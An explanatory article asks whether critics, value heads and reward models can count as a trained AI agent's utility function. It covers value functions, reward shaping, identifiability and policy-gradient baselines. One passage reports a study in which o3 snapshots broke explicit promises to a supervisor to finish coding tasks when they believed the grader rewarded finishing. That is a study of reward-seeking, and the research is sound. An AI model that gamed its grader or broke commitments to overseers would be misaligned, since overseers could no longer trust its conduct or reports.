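# Critics, value heads and reward models as candidate utility functions of trained AI agents

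## What are critics, value heads and reward models?

Critics, value heads and reward models are neural networks, or single outputs of neural networks, trained to give a situation or a finished piece of work one numerical score for how good it is. Developers use them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. Critics date from the early 1980s. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a value head, and OpenAI used a reward model to train the first ChatGPT.

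These scores also matter to people who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Many formal treatments of alignment compare a human's utility function with a machine's. A trained network comes with no utility function but often has one of these scores, which raises the question of whether the score could serve as its utility function.

### Rewards, returns and values

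A commuter's trip to the office can illustrate the basic terms. The *state*, s, is the situation in which the agent has to choose, such as standing at the bus stop at 8:10 with no bus in sight. An *action*, a, is one of the options, here waiting or walking. The *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and this commuter is equally likely to wait or walk. The *reward*, R(s,a), is the number assigned to a single step, in this example −1 for every minute of the trip.

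The *return* is the sum of rewards from some point on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1 the return from the bus stop is simply minus the number of minutes to the office. Three further quantities are built on it:

- the value function, V(s) = E[G | s], the return to expect from state s if the agent goes on following its policy;
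- the Q-function, Q(s,a) = E[G | s, a], the return to expect after taking action a first and following the policy from then on;
- the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Suppose waiting gets the commuter to work in 20 minutes on average and walking in 30. Then Q is −20 for waiting and −30 for walking, V is −25, and the advantages are +5 and −5. V depends on the policy as well as the situation. If the commuter starts always waiting, V at the same bus stop rises to −20, though neither the buses nor the rewards have changed.

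The discount factor γ, which the designer chooses, can affect whether an agent's values distinguish a better move from a worse one, even when the reward stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor of five cells, where reaching either end stops the episode and only the bottom end gives a reward of 1. Suppose a player starts in the middle cell and plays perfectly after the first move. With γ = 0, moving up and moving down are both worth 0, because neither gives an immediate reward. With γ = 1, both are worth 1, because the player can still reach the goal after a detour. Only a γ between 0 and 1 separates them. At γ = 0.9, for example, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up about 0.73.

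The same vocabulary fits language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the language model as the policy, the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or a fragment of one) as the action. Adding that token to the end of the text gives the new state. A conversation has nothing equivalent to winning a game that could serve as the reward, so developers have to construct one from data.

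### The critic

An actor-critic agent has two learned parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V or, in some designs, Q. The critic takes in a state (plus an action, if it estimates Q) and outputs one number, the return it predicts.

The critic learns from the agent's own experiences. In the basic version that Murphy describes, the agent acts in state s, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′. The learning algorithm then computes a target, r + γV(s′), which is the reward plus the critic's own estimate of what will follow. The algorithm learns only from the gap between this target and the old estimate V(s). Suppose the critic's estimate at the bus stop is −25. The commuter waits, a bus pulls up immediately, and a minute later the commuter is on board, where the estimate is −12. The reward for that minute is −1, so the target is −1 − 12 = −13 and the gap is +12. The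 algorithm raises the estimate for the bus stop and uses the same +12 to make waiting more likely next time.

So a critic learns partly from its own estimates, and the policy it evaluates keeps changing. Murphy recommends letting the critic learn faster than the actor so that its estimates reflect the current policy.

Language models can have critics too. In PPO, the algorithm behind much of the early work on chat assistants, the critic is a large language model. It estimates the remaining return at every token of an answer, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

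### The value head

The term "critic" refers to a role, while "value head" refers to a part of a network. A large shared body processes the input and feeds two small output layers: a policy head, which is used to choose the action, and a value head, which produces the value estimate. A single training loss adjusts the body and both heads together. Murphy describes actor-critic agents with this layout, in which the critic is the value head.

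An AlphaZero-style network takes a board position as input. Its policy head outputs a probability for each move, and its value head outputs a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. The network trains on games the program plays against itself. The value head's target for each position is the final result of the game it came from, whereas the commuter's critic learns from its own later estimates. There are no rewards along the way and no discounting, so the value is just the expected result. AlphaZero also uses the value head during play, when it searches through possible continuations.

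### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and gives the answer a single score. Lambert explains that developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a human judge, or now often an AI judge, preferred. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it the same.

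Once trained, the reward model supplies the reward that a game or the physical world would supply in ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy. A chat assistant in training may therefore have both a reward model, which scores the finished answer, and a critic, which predicts token by token roughly what that score will be. When a program can check the answer, as with much mathematics and code, developers can reward correct results directly, without a reward model.

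Some reward models closely resemble value functions. Lambert discusses *outcome reward models*, which output at every token the probability that the answer will turn out correct, and this is very close to an undiscounted value function. But an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of answers labelled right or wrong, whereas a critic learns from what the current policy writes, so its targets change as the policy changes.

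### What a utility function is

Decision theorists use "utility" in a precise sense that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The conditions are that the agent can compare any two gambles, that it never prefers in circles, that its preferences don't jump suddenly as probabilities shift, and that mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses its choice. The function u is called the agent's utility function. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which preferences it describes, so u and 2u + 5 describe the same agent.

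A score can rank every outcome correctly and still be the wrong utility function, though, because the relative spacing of the numbers also matters. Suppose arriving on time is worth 10 to the commuter, arriving a little late 6, and missing the meeting 0. A taxi is sure to be a little late. The bus is on time with probability 0.7 and otherwise so late that the commuter misses the meeting. The bus has the higher expected utility, 7 to 6, and still does under 2u + 5, 19 to 17. If we replace each number with its square root, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but the taxi now has the higher expected utility, 2.4 to 2.2.

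Reinforcement learning uses much of this theory. Murphy describes choosing a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards as an instance of maximising expected utility. On that reading, the return is the utility of a whole course of events, and V and Q are *expected* utilities. A reward model's score for a finished answer looks more like a utility itself than an expected one. This all describes an ideal agent that maximises expected return, which training aims to produce but may not.

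Real people also fit the theory badly. Lambert lists problems with applying the theorem to human feedback: measured preferences can be circular, they shift with how the options are presented on screen, and they drift over time. The human's utility function in a definition of alignment is therefore an idealisation too, like the machine's.

### Why definitions of alignment call for one

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) defines external alignment as an AI system maximising the human's expected utility. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an older and more elaborate definition, describing alignment as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it down by watching the human.

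"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a small office-supplies business. A parameter θ between 0 and 1 measures how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A human working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a real preference for them and make 90, which is worth 45.9 to this human, while 50 of each would be worth 50. So the human does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less at first but leads the robot to make 50 of each. The definition therefore covers teaching and learning as well as obedience. It also avoids making a robot want coffee for itself because it watches someone make coffee every morning.

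The designers of this game stipulate the robot's utility function, but any utility function a trained network has would need to be discovered. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three objectives: the one that training uses to select a network, the one, if any, that the network represents internally and searches with, and the one that an observer would infer from its behaviour. After training, only the network's internal workings determine its output, so two networks could earn the same rewards in training and pursue different things afterwards. Anyone applying a definition that compares utilities would therefore have to specify which utility to use.

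Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how much easier life becomes for someone who can ask. They wanted a kind of driving test for robots, a short list of questions that establishes whether a robot is aligned. Their definition looks only at results. Take the human's reward function, let V⋆(s) be the best expected return that any policy could achieve by it, and let V(s) be what the robot's policy achieves. The robot is aligned to within ε if

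V⋆(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s.

The formula does not include the robot's own utility, which becomes relevant when someone tries to check whether the formula holds. A tester who can only watch which actions the robot picks can never be certain of exact alignment, since the robot might choose differently the next time it visits the same state. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions with the highest Q under some reward function R′, and that R′ is a weighted sum of features that human and robot share. Under these assumptions, a tester can verify alignment exactly by reading the weights, sampling the rewards, querying the value functions, or asking the robot which of two courses of events it prefers.

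The value-function route bears most directly on critics. It relies on a simple subtraction:

R′(s) = Q⋆(s,a) − γE[V⋆(s′)]

The reward for the present state equals the value of acting now minus the discounted value of the next state. By querying a few of these values, the tester recovers the weights of the robot's reward function and checks them against a list of inequalities computed in advance from the human's reward function. The robot's weights need not equal the human's, because many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. They only have to make the robot's best policies a subset of the human's.

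The tests can be very short. In a small grid world with an island, a goal and water to avoid, two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. In a driving simulation with a synthetic human, one six-question test classified every case correctly. A pilot study with real human preferences reached only 72% accuracy.

The theorem relies mainly on the robot being rational, meaning that it acts on the values the tester reads. A critic's estimates satisfy the same subtraction when they are accurate, but they do so because they forecast the training reward under the current policy, whether that policy is good or bad. Applying the subtraction to a perfect critic therefore recovers the training reward, which the developers already had. It does not show whether the policy pursues that reward.

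Some definitions of alignment don't require a utility function. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common usage in which a system counts as aligned if it reliably does what people want. But reliability on the tasks tried so far gives little basis for predicting behaviour on new ones. A known utility function would provide that basis for an agent that really maximises it.

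### Why these scores are tempting candidates

The alternative to reading a utility function off the system is to infer one from its behaviour, but many different utility functions fit the same behaviour. As Brown and colleagues point out, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere. A learned score looks more promising because the developers know which output to read. It is also a single number, so they can use it to rank any two inputs and to average over gambles, as a utility function must allow. Some researchers already treat scores of this kind as goals in the right setting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) includes explicitly learned reward models in its concept of "internally-represented goals", and gives the example of an agent that plans using such a model.

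Critics, value heads and reward models output a score for any input in the right format, including inputs very different from anything in training. For example, the value head of an AlphaZero-style network will output a number between −1 and +1 for a chess position with twelve white queens, which no legal game can produce.

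## What would make such a score the system's utility function?

Producing a number for every input, including a chess position with twelve white queens, does not make a network's output a utility function. The numbers also have to relate in the right way to outcomes and to the system's choices. Four tests cover most of what people expect of a utility function:

1. The ranking test: the score measures how good an outcome is, rather than forecasting how much reward will follow it.
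2. The causal test: the system's choices depend on the score at run time, so changing the score would change the choices to match.
3. The transfer test: the score goes on matching the choices in situations unlike those in training.
4. The uniqueness test: the agent itself determines the score, apart from harmless rescaling such as replacing u with 2u + 5. If a developer could reverse the order in which the score ranks outcomes without changing anything the agent does, the score fails.

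### Two readings of "utility"

The tests a score must pass depend on what we mean by a utility function. On the behavioural reading, it is whatever function best summarises an agent's choices, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's u, and it need not exist anywhere inside the agent. On the mechanistic reading, it is a part of the system that helps produce those choices, such as a component that assigns numbers to possible results so that another component can pick the result with the highest number.

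The behavioural reading requires a score to pass the ranking, transfer and uniqueness tests, but not the causal test, because a score can accurately summarise behaviour without influencing it. However, such summaries are easy to produce. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which gives 1 for doing whatever the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. That function fits every observation but is useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what the bottle cap will do.

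On the mechanistic reading, the score must pass the ranking and causal tests. If the system computes its choices from the score, the score should mostly pass the transfer test too, though another part of the network might determine the choices in an unfamiliar situation. Uniqueness is easier to establish in one way, because the numbers can be read directly from the network. But any feature of those numbers that doesn't affect the choices is not evidence of what the agent wants.

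Mikulik (2019), who co-wrote the paper on learned optimisation with Hubinger, draws the same contrast in *Utility ≠ Reward*. Mikulik prefers looking inside the system, arguing that knowing how it decides explains more than generalising about what it does, but concedes that nobody had a good way to make the idea of an internal goal precise.

The critic appeals to people who favour the mechanistic reading because it is an identifiable part of the system. Whether it passes the causal test depends on the algorithm. A chat model trained with PPO can write its answers without the critic, while AlphaZero's search relies on the value head. The ranking and uniqueness tests are a problem even for a perfect critic, as a small example can show.

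### The key and the door

An agent starts without a key (state S). It can pick up the key (state K) and then open a door, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (state D). In S and K it can also wait, which earns nothing and changes nothing. Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that goes straight for the door. Working backwards from the end:

- V(D) = 0, because no reward follows;
- V(K) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1;
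- V(S) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

A perfect critic would output exactly these numbers. If we treat them as the utilities of states, holding the key ranks first, having no key ranks second, and having opened the door ranks last. An agent with that utility function would pick up the key and never open the door, whereas the actual agent opens it immediately.

The discrepancy arises because V counts only the reward still to come, and the agent has already received its one reward by the time it reaches D. If we add the reward already earned to the critic's forecast and discount everything back to the start, the total is 0.9 in each of S, K and D. So as long as everything goes to plan, a correct critic gives no reason to call one stage of the episode better than another.

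V also mixes several things that a utility function keeps separate. It mixes probability with value. If the lock jams half the time, ending the episode with no reward, V(K) drops to 0.5, although an open door is worth as much as before. The critic's output would be the same if the door always opened and the reward for opening it were 0.5. V also mixes means with ends, since the key scores 1 even though the reward function gives no reward for keys. Finally, V depends on the policy, as it did for the commuter. V(K) is 0 for an agent that picks up the key and then waits forever.

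A critic that estimates Q is less misleading. In state K, opening the door has a Q of 1 and waiting has a Q of 0.9, because the agent could still open the door a step later. In state S, picking up the key has a Q of 0.9 and waiting has a Q of 0.81. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q therefore gets the key and opens the door. The critic ranks the actions within each state correctly, and its numbers are misleading only when we compare them across states.

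### Changing the critic without changing the agent

That comparison across states has a deeper problem, which shows up in reward shaping, the common practice of adding bonus rewards to speed up learning. These bonuses can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

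Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that cannot do this. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number and gives finished states 0. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds to the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, a cyclist who rides in a circle gains nothing, because the bonuses on the way out and the penalties on the way back cancel.

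To see what this does to the critic, add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the same happens at every later step, and the potential of the final state is 0. Only −Φ(s₀) is left. So the bonuses change the return from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does next. For every policy, then,

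V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action available in s, so the order of the actions and the gaps between them don't change. As Klassen notes, the identities hold for any policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

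Now let Φ be V itself. The shaped reward for picking up the key is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the shaped reward for opening the door is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. Waiting costs 0.09 in S and 0.1 in K. A perfect critic for this reward outputs zero in every state, while the agent acts exactly as before. A different potential, with Φ(S) = 0 and Φ(K) = 5, makes the critic prefer having no key:

| Potential | V(S) | V(K) | V(D) | Q gap in S (take key − wait) | Q gap in K (open − wait) |
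|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Φ = V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Φ(S) = 0, Φ(K) = 5 | 0.9 | −4 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Something like the middle row could arise in practice. Klassen points out that Φ = V would make learning easy, so a designer who wants fast learning has a reason to choose a potential close to V. The closer the potential is to V, the less the critic's output varies across states.

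For several common algorithms, watching the agents learn is not enough to tell them apart. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a learner that receives the shaping bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. Their stored values still differ by Φ(s) at every step.

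V's ranking of states therefore fails the uniqueness test. Two agents can make identical choices in every situation while their critics, both perfectly accurate, rank the states in opposite orders. This also affects the mechanistic reading, because even if an agent consults its Q-values before every action, adding 5 to all the Q-values in one state leaves its choice there unchanged.

### What choices can reveal

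Behaviour does constrain the differences between Q-values within a state. An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action that is. A noisier agent reveals more. Suppose it picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. Then

ln[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)],

and the odds give away the gap. With β = 10, for instance, the agent holding the key opens the door about 2.7 times as often as it waits, in all three rows of the table.

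Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various kinds of evidence reveal about a reward function when the data are unlimited. The most encouraging result is for an agent's preferences between gambles over complete courses of events, which are close to what von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind. Leaving aside events that can never happen, these preferences determine the reward up to a positive multiple and shaping by a potential that is the same in every starting state. The multiple scales every return by the same factor and the shaping shifts every return by the same constant, so the remaining freedom is the familiar one of replacing a utility function u with, for example, 2u + 5.

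So an agent of this kind has a well-defined utility function, but only over whole histories. The function ranks "picked up the key and opened the door" but not "holding the key" by itself. A critic scores situations partway through a history, so it is the wrong kind of function to be the agent's utility function.

Behaviour leaves a second ambiguity, which matters for the transfer test. In the earlier example of the lock that jams half the time, suppose one reward function gives 1 if the door opens and 0 if the lock jams, and another does the reverse. Turning the key is worth 0.5 on average under both, so both predict exactly the same behaviour. If a locksmith then repairs the lock, turning the key becomes worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the second. Even a perfect Q-function from before the repair would not have revealed this difference, because its value for turning the key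 was 0.5 in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, and the consequences of every action change, then the old behaviour is compatible with any policy being optimal in the new environment. Observing the agent in several environments helps, because each one rules out reward functions that the others allow. But real training covers a limited range of environments, and the transfer test concerns environments outside that range.

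### Utility and reward

If V only forecasts reward, it forecasts the agent's utility only if that utility is the reward itself. Mikulik argues against assuming that the two are the same, distinguishing a system that some process has *optimised* for an objective from one that is itself *optimising* for an objective. A bottle cap is highly optimised for keeping liquid in but isn't pursuing anything. Evolution optimised humans for replication, but humans mostly pursue other things. Mikulik notes that if people cared about replication as such, donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular.

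Mikulik applies the distinction to an agent trained to find the exit in mazes where the exit door is always red. The developers then freeze the policy and put it in new mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent might still find the exit, it might fail and walk into walls, or it might competently find a red object every time. In the last case, one might say the agent's goal is reaching red things, even though the reward was always for reaching doors, so the difference between this agent and one that finds doors lies entirely in the policy.

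The essay also gives a mechanical reason for separating utility from reward. In standard training, the policy chooses each action without access to the reward, and the algorithm uses the reward only afterwards, to adjust the policy. At best the policy contains an accurate representation of what the reward was for. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely, to mean whatever goal the system pursues, and doesn't assume that trained agents maximise expected utility. A critic trained in the same mazes adds another learned representation. It too could have learned "red" or "door", and nothing so far guarantees that it learned the same one as the policy.

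Turner (2022) goes further in *Reward is not the optimization target*, claiming that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also claims that reward is not a kind of utility, because utility expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, whereas reward changes the network by strengthening some of its ways of choosing.

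The argument for the first claim is roughly as follows. A person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, and early in training those computations concern trash and bins. The robot later learns how the button works, but no press has ever strengthened a plan to seize it. A robot that wants trash in bins also has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that wants button presses and neglects the trash.

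Selecting for reward in training doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that want it. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching the door or reaching something red. This doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely, and Turner allows that agents may value reward to some lesser degree, as some people seem to.

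Shaping supports the second claim. When Φ = V, the reward for opening the door is 0 and the reward for waiting with the key is −0.1, but this doesn't mean that an open door is worthless. The claim is too strong, though, if it means that rewards can't express a ranking. From a given starting state, shaping shifts every return by the same constant, so the returns still rank complete courses of events as before. A designer can intend that ranking, but the first claim is about whether the trained network shares it.

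De Font-Reaulx (2026) takes a position between these two in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk about how reinforcement learning might describe humans and other animals. On this view, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity called basic value, much as a signal from the retina is evidence about distance. The agent seeks basic value, and its value function is an estimate of how much basic value to expect over the long term. This explains how someone who wants a doughnut can want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without receiving any new reward. It also explains why a person might refuse to stimulate their own reward system directly, since that would be like creating an optical illusion to fool oneself. If the signals systematically mislead, for instance by tracking sugar when basic value depends on healthy eating, the value estimates never become accurate. Even on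 this view, the utility would be basic value, and the value function is only a forecast of it.

### When an agent does pursue reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. Turner wrote in the essay itself that the choice of algorithm might matter for the first claim but shouldn't matter for the second, as long as the algorithm uses reward to compute its updates.

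Planning on an explicit reward is the clearest exception. Value iteration, a textbook method, starts with a table of zeros and repeatedly passes value backwards from rewarded states. In the key-and-door world, the first pass sets V(K) to 1 and the second sets V(S) to 0.9. The agent then takes the actions with the best results according to the table, so it always finds the reward. Turner gives the example of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, which the agent would set out for after enough passes. But he argues that real agents cannot try everything, so the theorems that guarantee this outcome don't apply to them. He grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, does maximise reward, but doubts that any practical system resembles it.

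However, practical systems can also search for high-reward options. In *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), an online discussion of Turner's essay, one contributor gives the example of a language model that drafts several answers and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. The whole procedure optimises that score, whether or not the language model itself does. A planner can instead look ahead a few steps and use a learned value function to estimate the reward after that. The learned values then partly replace the reward in evaluating plans, and the researcher Steven Byrnes compares them to desires.

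In the same discussion, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that even the limited version of Turner's first claim is too broad, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that learns to pursue reward by itself. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network with no memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose left. It keeps choosing left if someone swaps the levers after training. A second network has memory and is trained the same way, except that the levers are swapped from time to time and the network receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it goes unrewarded for a few tries, say five, and then switches to the other lever without further training.

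This is a good objection to any argument that relies on the policy never seeing the reward, since the second network takes the reward as an input. It is weaker against Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which is an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the lever example, getting reward is the task, so the example can't distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues the task.

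By the time reinforcement learning starts, language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and grading, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reward-focused reasoning from the beginning. Turner acknowledged this complication in 2022 but had not analysed it. Partly because of it, he now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during reinforcement learning and before any safety training, aim to satisfy their grader or their developers. Both aims produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader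 rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

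The growing gap counts against any confident claim that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to reward. It does not settle Turner's first claim, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to what the model believes the grader rewards, and they do not distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The result also does not show that a critic is the model's utility function, because the researchers influenced the model's choices by changing the policy's beliefs about its grader, not any critic's output.

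## Does the critic steer the agent or only its training?

If the o3 snapshots had a critic, editing its output after training would probably have changed nothing, because language models normally run without one. A simple way to apply the causal test to any algorithm is to delete the score from the finished agent and check whether the agent's behavior changes. A score fails the test if deleting it changes nothing, but it can still have mattered earlier if its errors got into the policy during training.

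### Why a wrong baseline cancels out

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO move the policy's parameters in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Take a single choice, where action a earns R(a). The expected reward is J = Σ π(a)R(a), summed over the actions. Since ∇π(a) = π(a)∇ln π(a), its gradient is

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇ln π(a) = E[R(a) ∇ln π(a)].

The right-hand side is an average over the agent's actions, so the learning algorithm can estimate it by letting the agent act and recording the rewards. The term ∇ln π(a) is the direction that makes action a more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction.

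The critic enters as a *baseline*, a number b that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before each update. This adds −b·E[∇ln π(a)] to the gradient, but

E[∇ln π(a)] = Σ π(a) ∇ln π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇(Σ π(a)) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing all of them up equally does nothing. In a longer task, the return replaces R, the critic's V(s) replaces b, and the same calculation holds in every state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that any function can serve as a baseline if it does not depend on the action.

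A small example shows what the baseline does change. An agent chooses with equal probability between a good action that earns 1 and a bad action that earns 0. Each action has a logit, a raw number that the policy converts into a probability. The derivative of ln π with respect to the good action's logit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if the agent took the good action and −0.5 if it took the bad one. Multiplying this by the reward minus the baseline b gives a sampled gradient of 0.5(1 − b) after the good action and 0.5b after the bad one.

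| Baseline b | Gradient after the good action | Gradient after the bad action | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 22.6 |

The true value of this situation is 0.5, and with that baseline every sample gives exactly the right update. With a baseline of 10, taking the good action makes it much *less* likely next time, and the updates are correct only on average over many tries. Estimating the average update as precisely as with a baseline of zero would take 361 times as many samples. So a badly wrong critic slows learning, but the average update still moves the agent toward higher training reward.

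A single training run can still go wrong in ways that averages don't show. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the same pair of rewards with a baseline of −1 in *Beyond variance reduction*. Both actions then look better than expected, so whichever one the agent takes becomes more likely. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after rare actions, and ran it 100 times at each of three step sizes. The agent got stuck on the bad action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

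Chung and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which the baseline with the least variance can leave the agent stuck, while a noisier one guarantees that it finds the best action. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, later proved that natural policy gradient finds the best action if the baseline is the true value and the step sizes are suitably controlled. The variance is still unbounded, so they attribute the baseline's benefit to less aggressive updates.

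The critic can therefore affect which policy a training run ends with. But a baseline of −1 doesn't rank the two actions. The unlucky runs ended on the bad action because the updates reinforced early chance choices, so the result isn't evidence about whether the critic stores a preference.

### When the critic's errors reach the policy

The cancellation works only if the critic's estimate doesn't depend on the action. The commuter's update broke this condition because it used the critic's estimate for being on the bus, which resulted from the decision to wait. Using a later estimate in place of the actual return is called *bootstrapping*. It reduces noise because the learner doesn't have to wait for everything that happens later, but it also lets the critic's mistakes affect the policy.

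Suppose the rewards in the two-action example arrive one step late. The good action leads to state X, from which a reward of 1 follows. The bad action leads to state Y, from which nothing follows. The critic has these backwards, with estimates of 0.2 for X and 0.6 for Y. PPO usually computes advantages by *generalised advantage estimation*, which has a setting λ between 0 and 1 for how much to rely on actual results. With γ = 1, the advantage here works out as

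λ × (actual reward) + (1 − λ) × (estimate for the next state) − V(s).

V(s) drops out on average, as before, but the other estimate doesn't. The expected gradient on the good action's logit is 0.25 × [λ − 0.4(1 − λ)], which is 0.25 at λ = 1, about 0.23 at λ = 0.95 and −0.1 at λ = 0. When λ is below about 0.29, training makes the bad action more likely. At λ = 0 the policy learns entirely from the critic's estimates of the two states, and if those estimates never improved, it would end up always choosing the bad action, Y.

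With a λ of 0.95, the update in this example depends mostly on the actual reward, because the reward is only one step away. In a long answer from a language model, the reward may be thousands of tokens away, and its weight shrinks by a factor of λ at each token. After 100 tokens the weight is about 0.006, so the updates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, set λ to 1 in their main experiments, so the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the final reward minus the baseline V(s). A wrong baseline still has some influence on the result in PPO, because PPO takes several steps on each batch and limits how far they can go, and the limit works differently for positive and negative advantages.

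A policy trained with a low λ may therefore have learned to reach states that the critic overrated, but none of this gives the critic a role at run time.

### How far trained critics are from the truth

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) made the first careful measurements of critic accuracy, using simulated robots trained to walk and hop with PPO and an older relative, TRPO. It compared each critic's estimates with the returns the agents actually got. In situations held out from training, the estimates were off by about 50%. But even there, the critics accurately predicted their training target, which was the critic's previous estimate plus an estimated advantage. On the training data, their estimates were also close to the actual returns.

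Ilyas and colleagues also measured how much these critics reduced the noise in the gradient. They built a near-perfect baseline by fitting a value function to five million samples, and it reduced the noise far more than the agents' own critics did. With the roughly 2,000 samples used in a normal update, the agents' critics were only slightly better than no baseline at all. Still, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so a critic can estimate value poorly and be very useful in training.

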